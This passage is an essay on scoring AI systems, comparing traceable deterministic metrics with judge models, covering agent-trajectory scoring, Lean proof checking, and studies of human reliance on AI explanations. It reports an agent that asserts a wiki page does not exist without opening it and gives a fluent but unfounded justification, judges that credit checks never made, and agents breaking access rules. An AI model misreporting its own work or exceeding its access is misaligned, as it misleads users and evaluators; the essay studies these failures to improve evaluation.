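The gain from a correction depends on the size of the graphs. In a graph of a hundred facts, fixing the cause would add only about 0.01. Some metrics avoid this by adding a fixed amount for each error. *ReplaySCM* (2026), a benchmark in which models infer causal mechanisms from the results of interventions, reports both an F1 score for the links in the causal graph and the structural Hamming distance, which adds 1 for every missing, extra or reversed link. Our output is at a distance of five from its reference, and correcting the cause reduces the distance to three.

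These two metrics treat a reversed arrow differently. If a system writes that the shutdown caused the leak, the Hamming distance goes up by 1, while F1 counts the mistake twice, as a missing fact and an unsupported one. *Cloudra* (2026) scores the chemical reaction mechanisms that an AI system proposes. Its graph score deducts points for missing steps but not for extra ones. Under that rule, neither of the unsupported facts about the water plant would lower the score. All three scores are traceable, so a reader can see which errors each designer chose to count.

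The program also needs a rule for deciding when two facts match. "The plant closed because of the leak" means the same as "leak – caused – shutdown", but a literal comparison would treat them as different. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) avoids this problem in a test where models diagnose what went wrong in an agent's run. A program first numbers the events in the log, and the model must refer to them by number and choose each error's mechanism from a fixed list. The scorer then compares identifiers rather than wording.

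An all-or-nothing rule would also be traceable, but it would score the water-plant output 0 both before and after the correction. *DeepWeb-Bench* rejected pass-or-fail scoring of whole tasks because most or all of the agents it tested would have failed every task.

### Scoring an agent from its log

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies this kind of scoring to agents that answer questions from company records. An agent may give a correct answer after reading a file it had no permission to open, or state that a document doesn't exist without looking for it. *GroundEval* therefore scores both the answer and the trajectory, which is the recorded series of searches and files that led to the answer.

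The rules come from a contract, a file that sets out where the agent must look, which records it may use and what the correct answer is. Software drafts the contract by observing a run of the agent, and a person reviews it. A program then gives an answer score and a trajectory score, each between 0 and 1, and combines them with weights that depend on the type of question:

| Track | Sample question | Answer weight | Trajectory weight |
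|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known by 5 March that a customer might leave? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual | Would an earlier fix have brought the incident review forward? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Silence | Did anyone write a review of this incident? | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The program multiplies the result by (1 − v)², where v is the share of the agent's actions that broke the rules on access and dates. A violation rate of 25% leaves 56% of the score, and a rate of 50% leaves 25%. Flynt chose the square so that an agent cannot make up for frequent violations by answering well.

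He tested this on an invented company with 72 people and 22,530 logged events. One Silence question asked whether a page involving an employee named Jamie had appeared on the company's wiki on 2 March 2026. The page had appeared, and the contract listed it among eleven records to check. The agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never opened the page and answered that it didn't exist. Its explanation was fluent and cited a real-looking meeting and a different wiki page.

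Flynt gave the question and this explanation to two judge models. Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.90 and credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval gave 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, with no violations to deduct, so the final score was 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. The paper's abstract gives GroundEval's score as 0.000, which is only the answer score.

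The comparison put the judges at a disadvantage because they saw neither the log nor the correct answer, so they couldn't have found out which pages the agent had opened. Flynt replies that a judge could verify this reliably only if someone also supplied the log, the access rules and the list of places to search in a form that a program can check. He argues that the contract would then determine the result, so the judge's opinion would add nothing.

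Flynt is right about a question as simple as whether the agent opened a certain page, which a program can answer by looking for one entry in the log. But he reports no trial in which judges had the log, so this case doesn't show how often they would have missed the entry. Even without the log, a judge with the answer key would probably have failed the agent's answer, because it was wrong. Flynt's main concern is correct answers that rest on improper evidence, but the answers in all three of his worked examples were wrong or nearly so, scoring 0, 0 and 0.062.

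The 0.273 is also less traceable than the 0.191. Flynt describes the trajectory score in words but gives no formula. The number matches 3/11, which suggests that the agent covered three of the eleven listed records, but he reports the agent's search coverage as zero. A reader has to go to the published code to find out where the 0.273 came from.

### Catching mistakes in published scores

When the formula is public, readers can find errors that the people who ran the evaluation missed. In another of Flynt's examples, an agent broke the access rules seven times. Its answer score was 0, its trajectory score was 0.384, and Flynt gives its final score as 0.230. But 0.6 × 0.384 is 0.230, so the penalty for the violations seems to be missing. If half the agent's actions had been violations, the final score should have been 0.058.

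*Matter to Mechanism* has a more serious problem. Its overall score is a weighted average of six scores that a program computes: coherence of reasoning (0.20), fit to the problem (0.20), mechanistic detail (0.18), novelty (0.15), plausibility (0.15) and how well the problem is broken down (0.12). Sourav and colleagues publish each system's average on all six, so anyone can redo the sum. The last two columns of this table do so, once with all six scores and once without novelty, with the other five weights scaled up to add to 1:

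| System | Published | All six scores | Without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses from the literature | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.423 |
| ChemDFM-8B | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.374 |
| Gemini-Retrieval | 0.388 | 0.438 | 0.388 |
| AI-Researcher | 0.386 | 0.432 | 0.386 |
| Open Co-Scientist | 0.379 | 0.430 | 0.379 |
| Gemini-Weak | 0.379 | 0.419 | 0.379 |

The published figures for the top two rows include novelty, and those for the other four appear to leave it out. Sourav and colleagues report that ChemDFM-8B, a model specialised in chemistry, was the best of the AI systems. But three of the other four AI systems in the table beat it if every row includes all six scores, and all four beat it if every row leaves out novelty.

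A reader can find this error with a calculator because the weights and the component scores are both published. Rerunning the whole evaluation would also be quick, since the program takes less than 90 seconds on an ordinary processor. Sourav and colleagues estimate that grading the 2,645 proposals with a judge model would cost $150 to $400. The error was published anyway, and a traceable score protects readers only if someone checks the arithmetic.

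### Why the score is low and why the system failed

The developer with the water-plant graph knows exactly why F1 was 0.737, but not why her system blamed the storm. The score would be the same whether the system misread a sentence, never reached the page about the leak, or found the right cause and then wrote down the wrong one.

GroundEval traces a score one step further back, because the log shows what the agent did before it answered. In the Counterfactual example, the agent had to decide whether an incident had led to a message to an outside contact. It opened the incident ticket, which listed the conversation connecting the two, but answered that there was no link without opening that conversation. A developer can see the missed step in the log. To find out whether a different prompt, a better search tool or a better model would have prevented it, she would have to change one of these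 and run the agent again.

Because Flynt's scoring is deterministic, he is right that any change in score between two versions of a model must come from a change in the agent's behaviour. But an agent can also behave differently on two attempts with the same model, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.35 after an update may be due to chance. The developer needs several runs of each version to find out.

The same caution applies to low scores on a named quality. Several systems in *Matter to Mechanism* scored about 0.04 for mechanistic detail, and Sourav and colleagues conclude that these systems reason coherently but are weak on mechanisms. Part of that score counts terms from fixed lists, along with physical quantities and the names of laboratory techniques. The low scores can be traced to proposals that contained few of these. The systems may have little knowledge of mechanisms, or they may write in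 general terms unless asked for details.

### Weights that somebody chose

Readers can see that GroundEval gives 70% of a Silence score to the trajectory. Flynt's reason, that proving an absence is harder than asserting it, is sensible but would support 60% or 80% equally well. If he had reversed the weights, the agent that missed the wiki page would have scored 0.082 instead of 0.191. *Cloudra*'s overall score weights the reaction graph at 0.1, physical consistency at 0.3 and accuracy at 0.6, so a proposal whose graph covers nothing in the reference can still reach 0.9.

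One precaution is to publish the components separately, as *Cloudra* does, so that readers can apply their own weights. Another is to test whether other weights change the ranking. Sourav and colleagues tried three alternatives and found that the order of the systems hardly changed, but the novelty problem seems to affect this check too. With equal weights, they report 0.330 for Gemini-Retrieval and 0.442 for ChemDFM-8B, but the average of Gemini-Retrieval's six published scores is 0.450, which would put it ahead.

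Evaluators can also derive the weights from human judgements. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) combines several metrics of whether a model's answer is faithful to its source. It sets the weight of each metric by fitting a tree-based statistical model to human ratings of answers from 1 to 5. The combined metric agreed better with human judgements in every domain tested. These weights are better justified than weights based on a designer's intuition, but they depend on who did the rating, and they could be imprecise because each domain had only about a hundred rated samples. A tree-based formula is also harder to work through by hand than a weighted average.

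### When a language model draws the graph

In the water-plant example, the system produced a graph, but most systems produce prose, which has to be turned into a graph before a program can compare anything. Malin and colleagues used a trained parsing model for this step. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, used GPT-5.4.

Patel, a physician, wanted to know whether language models reason in similar ways about similar patients. Five models diagnosed 50 published cases under three prompts, which gave 750 written explanations. GPT-5.4 turned each explanation into a graph with an average of 47 items, such as symptoms and possible diagnoses, and 59 links between them. A fixed formula then scored the similarity of any two graphs, so anyone who has both graphs can repeat the calculation and get the same score.

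The graphs themselves are less dependable. When GPT-5.4 extracted a graph from the same explanation twice, the two graphs had an average similarity of 0.825. When Claude Opus 4.7 did the second extraction, the similarity fell to 0.593. For comparison, graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466. On clinical content alone (features, diagnoses and descriptive terms), the similarity was 0.432 between two extractions by GPT-5.4 and only 0.125 between extractions by the two models.

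Patel compared 30 of the graphs with the original explanations and judged 98.4% of the links correct. But two extractors can both be right and still label the same symptom differently, and the formula treats different labels as different symptoms. So a developer who gets a low similarity score can't tell from the formula whether the two explanations differed or the extractor used different words. She would have to read both explanations to find out. She also can't predict what the new graph will look like if she edits one sentence of an explanation.

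Because the last step was traceable, Patel could see what made up the similarity score. The formula gives 45% of the weight to two structural measures, the pattern of links and the share of links that distinguish one diagnosis from another. Nearly all graphs scored high on both, and the two measures together supplied about 89% of the average score. Another 11% came from pairs where neither graph had descriptive terms such as "acute-onset", which the formula counted as perfect agreement. Shared symptoms and diagnoses supplied about 0.3%. Someone who saw only the overall similarity of 0.456 could easily have mistaken it for moderate clinical agreement.

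### Checked proofs and unchecked meanings

Mathematicians can write theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Scoring an AI system's proofs this way leaves very little to opinion.

Nobody can redo all of these checks by hand, though. A person can check any single step but has to trust a program for the rest. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to examine the proof, reports that an ordinary computer ran out of memory and that checking the proof needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

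That program can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on faults in Lean's kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, says that AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses. Lean now comes with four more kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. One of these, con-leche, has a computer-checked proof of its consistency, which assumes that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Another is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

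Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the theorem is the wrong one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

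A mistranslation that happens to be true is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum, meaning there is a point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. If a translator swaps the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", the statement becomes that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since both can be the same point.

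Other errors come from Lean's conventions. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to translate a textbook statement that a non-empty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains all products and inverses of its members. The textbook assumed that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's mathematical library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's translation but doesn't contain the identity.

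Zhang and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They gave 227 university-level statements to eight systems and counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two judge models each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for having the same meaning. The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also met the judges' threshold. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but fell below the threshold, and agreed that 54 were wrong. So even with a program checking everything it could, the evaluators relied on judge models to assess meaning and on people to check the judges.

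Letting GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages widened the gap between the number of translations that compiled and the number that counted as faithful. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 counted as faithful. With the error messages, 203 compiled and 127 counted as faithful. The model got many more statements right, but the number that compiled without being faithful rose from 9 to 76.

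Readers of AI-written mathematics face the same question of what a formal statement means. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems have code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. An expert can usually tell by reading the formal statement, but some statements depend on many definitions. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the best evidence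 that the statement is right.

Newer models make far fewer translation errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, about 95% of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each model and rejected 54 translations that had compiled. Two other models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed these rejections and found only four real errors. Most of the remaining rejections were the judge's mistakes.

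The share of a judge's rejections that are correct depends on how many of the translations are unfaithful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% are correct, because there are many more faithful translations to reject by mistake. The strongest evidence against GPT-5.2 as a judge came from Lean, which verified proofs that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

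## The argument from checkable scores to trust

Several designers of evaluations prefer deterministic scores because people can check where each point was lost. Their views fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. A person's trust in a score is warranted only if she can get at reasons for the score.
2. A deterministic, traceable metric supplies those reasons with every score.
3. A judge model's verdict does not supply them, even when a rationale comes with it.
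4. The warrant for trusting a verdict must therefore come from external mechanisms, such as rubrics, human audits and reproducibility requirements.
5. External mechanisms give a less complete warrant, or cost more, than reasons that arrive with the score.

If all five are true, evaluators should use a deterministic metric wherever a suitable one exists.

If a program scores proposals by counting causal connectives, the count can explain exactly why a proposal scored 0.5 without giving anyone grounds to think its reasoning is bad.

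### Who makes the argument

Sourav and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument in an appendix to *Matter to Mechanism*, where they explain why they don't use a judge model to score their six core metrics. A program gives the same score whatever happens to a commercial model, and it costs almost nothing to run. People can also inspect the program to find out why a system did badly, whereas a judge model might give them only "a single opaque judgment".

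Their own example shows what they have in mind. Two proposals address a battery cathode that conducts poorly and loses capacity. The specific one recommends adding fluorine, shrinking the particles and coating them with carbon, and explains what each step does. The vague one recommends "optimizing composition and microstructure". The last column of this table multiplies each difference by its weight:

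| Metric | Weight | Specific proposal | Vague proposal | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.006 |
| Fit to the problem | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.22 | +0.024 |
| Mechanistic detail | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.03 | +0.070 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.005 |
| Plausibility | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.51 | +0.047 |
| Breakdown of the problem | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.52 | +0.011 |
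| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.599 | 0.458 | +0.141 |

Half of the gap comes from mechanistic detail. A judge model could also write that the second proposal is vague, but nobody could work out from its rationale how much the vagueness had cost. (The paper prints totals of 0.608 and 0.403, which don't follow from its weights.)

*DeepWeb-Bench* describes its scoring rule as "an explicit per-cell rule rather than a free-form judge". An answer gets 1 if its value and derivation are within tolerance, 0.5 if it is partly correct, 0.25 if it is a marginally relevant attempt, and 0 otherwise. But GPT-5.5 applies the rule, so each score is still a judge model's verdict under a rubric, including on what counts as "marginally relevant". GPT-5.5 also powers the top-ranked system, which scored 33.4% against 31.8% for the runner-up.

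These verdicts do have external support. People graded a sample of 200 cells, and their agreement with GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The designers also publish the sources and derivation behind each reference answer, so outsiders can check a verdict without knowing how GPT-5.5 reached it.

One cell is for the gross profit per vehicle of the Chinese carmaker BYD. The reference answer multiplies revenue from cars (602 billion yuan) by the profit margin on cars (20.2%) and divides by 4.27 million vehicles, which gives about 28,500 yuan. A system running GPT-5.5 used the company's total revenue (777 billion yuan) instead and got half marks. The paper reports that this answer was 34% too low, but using total revenue, which is larger, should make it 29% too high. A judge model did the grading, but a reader can still find the paper's error with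 a calculator. When the evaluator publishes a worked answer, readers can check the grounds for a judge model's verdict.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* sets a stricter standard, because in its example a wrong score could kill someone. Clegg and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York and at a hospital in Bradford, built AI agents that assess patients before surgery. One agent plays the anaesthetist and lists the risks, while others play specialists such as a cardiologist. A judge model compares the anaesthetist's list with each specialist's and returns a score from 0 to 100. The list must include, for instance, past treatment with the chemotherapy drug bleomycin, because high oxygen levels during an operation can cause fatal lung damage in someone who took the drug years earlier.

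The score looks traceable. Coverage of the specialist's risks and handling of critical items count for 30% each, correctness and specificity together for 20%, and priorities and recommended actions for 10% each. Missing a major critical item limits the critical-item part of the score to 0.4. With that limit alone, an otherwise nearly perfect list could still score around 80, so a further rule caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person.

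But the judge model calculates the scores. Its explanation of the coverage score was a formula, the number of matched items divided by the total. That formula was not in the prompt, which only requested the percentage of risks that the anaesthetist's list "also captures". The prompt also included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies, but no amount. Passing the division to a calculator would help, but the judge would still have to recognise "arterial oxygen saturation" and "SpO₂" as the same thing. And if the anaesthetist and the specialist both overlook bleomycin, the score is still high because their lists agree.

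Clegg and colleagues conclude that a safety claim needs explicit instructions for quantifying each metric, traceable evidence of what the judge used, and "proof of deterministic calculations". They don't rule out judge models, because they accept that many language tasks have no deterministic evaluation. For those tasks, they suggest combining several weighted metrics and bringing in a person when the evaluators disagree. Their argument concerns what would count as evidence of safety, and they report no error rates for judge models.

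### Interpretable models and impersonal rules

People had the same argument earlier about models that predict crime or illness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes an interpretable model, whose workings a person can follow, from a black box that comes with an explanation. In the work she criticises, the explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Nobody would need the black box if the simpler model always matched it. But if the two match only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

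A model that closely imitates another model's scores can still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that approximated COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She also points to a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, that predicts as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistyped 1% of them, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error.

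In the argument about evaluation, the metric corresponds to Rudin's interpretable model and the judge's rationale to the explanation. The analogy is imperfect because a judge model writes its own rationale, whereas Rudin's explanations come from a second model. More seriously, Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age. The claim applies well to ownership graphs and database records but badly to essays, for which the transparent metrics are poor.

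*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply to this line of criticism, argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a doctor's working understanding of a system and the accuracy of the decisions the doctor and system reach together. If so, an unfaithful rationale could still be useful, provided it helps people notice mistakes.

An older argument for fixed rules comes from *Trust in Numbers* (1995), in which the historian Theodore Porter claims that officials and experts adopt strict quantitative procedures mostly when outsiders distrust them. Colleagues who know one another can rely on personal judgement, but outsiders can't easily assess that judgement, so they ask for a rule that leaves little room for it. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit analysis more rigid as powerful opponents challenged its projects.

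Porter's history helps explain why a team might be happy to use a judge model on its own drafts while a buyer wants a fixed metric for a public ranking. But strangers can accept a rule that isn't accurate, and writing the rule still requires personal judgement.

### Whether a good track record is enough

Some philosophers would reject premise 1, that warranted trust requires reasons the person can access. Under Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. For example, a person can reasonably expect good coffee from a reliable espresso machine without knowing how it works.

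In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply a version of this theory to computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person if she can't access and check every step that justifies the result. An epidemic simulation has far too many steps for anyone to check. Like Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it can be both fully deterministic and opaque. If trust required following every step, scientists would have to give up most of their simulations.

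They don't think scientists can just assume that a simulation is reliable, though. Someone who relies on it should be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works, and they list four sources of such reasons. Their list was written for simulations, but it transfers to judge models without much strain:

| Source of reliability | For a simulation | For a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The code solves the equations, and the results match measurements | The software reads verdicts correctly, and they match known answers |
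| Robustness | Differently built simulations give the same result | Unrelated judge models agree |
| History | Earlier uses succeeded or failed | Earlier verdicts held up or didn't |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists find the results credible | Specialists find the verdicts credible |

Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger sources than expert knowledge alone, which they consider weak because experts can be idiosyncratic. Each source also needs support of its own. A human audit shows little if the auditors are careless, so someone has to check the auditors. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

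All four are external mechanisms in the sense of premise 4. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of the theory, contrasts justification from access to an algorithm's inner workings with justification from outside evidence about methods, expertise and performance. In its example of an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals, access to the workings would justify believing the label, but the outside evidence shows that the algorithm is unreliable.

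London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors often can't explain how a treatment works. According to the summary in *“Just” Accuracy?*, he holds that accuracy established by evidence matters most in a medical AI system. Critics of explainability have gone further and called a preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", arguing that it could reduce accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against that charge.

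So premise 1 is plausible only on a loose reading. A person should have some reason to rely on a score, but it could be a reason to trust the instrument rather than the steps of the calculation. On that reading, a judge model that needs external support is in the same position as a thermometer. A defender of the argument then has to show that seeing the steps gives people something that a good track record doesn't.

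### A sealed instrument and an open rule

Suppose an evaluator can mark answers pass or fail using either a sealed instrument that is right 99% of the time, without any explanation, or an open rule that is right 80% of the time, with every step visible.

The sealed instrument is better for ranking systems. Suppose system A really passes 60% of a large set of tasks and system B passes 55%. If the instrument is right on 99% of each system's answers, its errors can move either pass rate by at most one point, so A must score higher. The open rule's errors could move each rate by as much as 20 points. If they fall at random, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many tasks to detect it as reliably as with the sealed instrument. If they fall mostly on A, perhaps because A writes dates in a format that the rule rejects, B could score higher however many tasks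 the evaluator adds.

However, the 99% figure must come from comparing the instrument's verdicts with correct ones. One error in 100 checks is compatible with a true error rate of around 5%. The checks may also have involved older systems that made different mistakes. A buyer who doesn't know how many checks were made, or on which systems, has to take the manufacturer's word for the figure.

In a dispute over one score, however, a team whose answer failed under the open rule can point to the step that went wrong. Under the sealed instrument, the team can only insist that its answer was right, and the evaluator can only reply that the instrument rarely errs. This is unsatisfactory even if the evaluator is probably correct. *“Just” Accuracy?* similarly argues that when AI systems allocate medical resources, a fair procedure requires explainability as well as accurate results.

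The team needs reasons, but they don't have to come from the instrument. A person could mark the contested answer from scratch and explain the result. This works well if disputes are rare and people can judge the answers. An evaluator who receives hundreds of complaints would have much less work with the open rule.

Overall accuracy can be misleading for a release decision. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 outputs are dangerous. An instrument that passes everything is right 990 times, so it meets the 99% standard while missing every dangerous output. An open rule might catch all ten and wrongly flag 200 harmless outputs. It would be right only 80% of the time, but almost any official would prefer it because people could review the 210 flagged outputs before release.

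The official could have found the sealed instrument's fault without opening it if someone had reported its misses and false alarms separately. Visible steps help her most when the new model differs from those the instrument was tested on. She can then read the rule and look for dangerous outputs it would miss. With a sealed instrument, she has to collect new cases and test it again.

### What the external support costs

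According to premise 5, external support is less complete than built-in reasons or costs more. The claim about cost seems right for *Matter to Mechanism*, whose program is far cheaper to run than a judge model would be. But that comparison leaves out the cost of finding out whether the metrics are any good.

Sourav and colleagues call their metrics "transparent operational proxies" and leave larger studies with experts to future work. Some of their outside evidence comes from judge models. They compared the overall scores with the preferences of two Gemini models on 50 problems for each pair of systems. Agreement with the metric was 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement between the two Gemini models was even lower (0.32), partly because Pro returned so many ties. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the preference about 24% of the time. They also used GPT-5.5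 to check 50 of the benchmark's problem records. Only 31 replies were usable, and 26 of those records passed all four criteria.

Sourav and colleagues rightly treat these results as weak evidence and list several other checks. Still, their metrics also need external support, because the formulas show how a proposal got its score but don't establish that the score measures scientific quality. Premise 4 therefore separates the two kinds of score less clearly than it first appears to.

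A fixed metric still has one advantage over a judge model. After a good validation study, an evaluator can keep using the metric for years, provided that the systems it scores don't change too much, whereas a judge model needs a new study whenever its provider replaces it.

### What people do with visible reasons

Reasons can improve people's decisions only if someone uses them. Researchers have tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how an AI system works, though mostly with predictions and advice rather than evaluation scores. In these experiments, it is important to distinguish more trust from better-placed trust. A person trusts a system more if she accepts its output more often, and her trust is better placed if she accepts the correct outputs and rejects the wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output, and it measures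 what people do with an AI system's advice separately from how much they say they trust it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some saw a version of the model with two features and others a version with eight.

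People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box, but both groups stayed equally close to its predictions. A survey of confidence would therefore have been misleading about how much people relied on the model.

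For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gave a price that was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment, with lower prices. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, but not among participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

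These were members of the public with little reason to study the formula. But the researchers chose the strange apartments because they could see that the formula overvalued bathrooms, which would have been harder to find out from a black box. Transparency may therefore help an auditor looking for faults more than a busy person reading one result after another.

Later experiments with written explanations give mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants saw an AI system's answer with one of four kinds of support:

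| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations increased participants' trust and made it better placed. Judging by the figures, the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so participants who saw only its answers would have scored higher by copying them all. Those who read the explanations scored higher than copying would have, but they still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

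This result suggests that a judge's rationale can be useful to readers. It can direct them to the relevant step of an argument, which they can then check themselves, whether or not that step affected the model's decision. LSAT questions suit this kind of checking because everything the reader needs is on the page. But if a rationale includes praise for searching files that an agent never opened, the reader can't check this without the agent's log.

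In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the benefit was smaller and more one-sided. Adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting the advice into separate parts for different kinds of input made people less likely to override it when it was wrong, even though this might seem to make the advice easier to check.

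*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites further evidence of this problem. In one study, explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while showing sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. In another, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

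The effort of checking may explain part of the variation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat overreliance as a choice in which people skip the check if it takes more effort than the likely mistake seems to justify. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more when good performance earned a higher reward. A list of two false links and four missing ones takes far less effort to check than a table of several thousand matched words.

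*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question about evaluation scores. It presents Evalet, a tool that breaks a judge model's assessment into pieces. Suppose a chatbot tells a small child that immune cells called T cells shoot microscopic guns. An ordinary judge might give the explanation a middling grade for age-appropriateness, with a paragraph of reasons. Evalet highlights the phrase about guns, labels it as war imagery and marks it as negative. The overall score is the share of highlighted fragments marked positive, so three out of four gives 75%.

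Ten people who had worked on projects with language models used two versions of the tool, one with the fragments and one with only an overall score and a written justification. Each reviewed a judge model's assessments of 100 horror stories with one version and 100 advertisements with the other, and had 15 minutes per set to list problems. They found an average of 3.4 problems in the judge's assessments with fragments and 2.3 without. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with ten participants the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

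Other results were less favourable to the fragments. With the fragments, participants listed fewer problems in the stories and advertisements themselves (2.7 against 3.6), though this difference may be due to chance. They were more confident that they could fix the problems they found (5.1 out of 7 against 3.0), but some said the fragments made them lose sight of the whole text. When participants tried to correct the judge's criteria, the fragments seemed to help with the advertisements (77% success against 73%) and hurt with the horror stories (25% against 38%), but only five people did each task in each version.

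One participant said the fragments didn't increase his trust but made it "easier to verify my trust". With only the overall justification, some accepted a perfect score if the summary sounded sensible, while another ignored the justifications because he didn't trust them. Most used the scores to decide which outputs to read, even when they didn't understand the scores. This suggests that itemised scores can lead to better-placed trust, but the evidence comes from interviews. Kim and colleagues counted the problems that participants reported and had no independent list of the judge's errors, so they couldn't measure how often someone accepted a bad assessment or rejected a good one.

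The tool also misses some errors. In a separate test on texts where people had already marked the errors, it found about 90% of the marked passages. Someone who checks only the highlighted fragments will miss the remaining 10%, with no sign on the screen that they exist.

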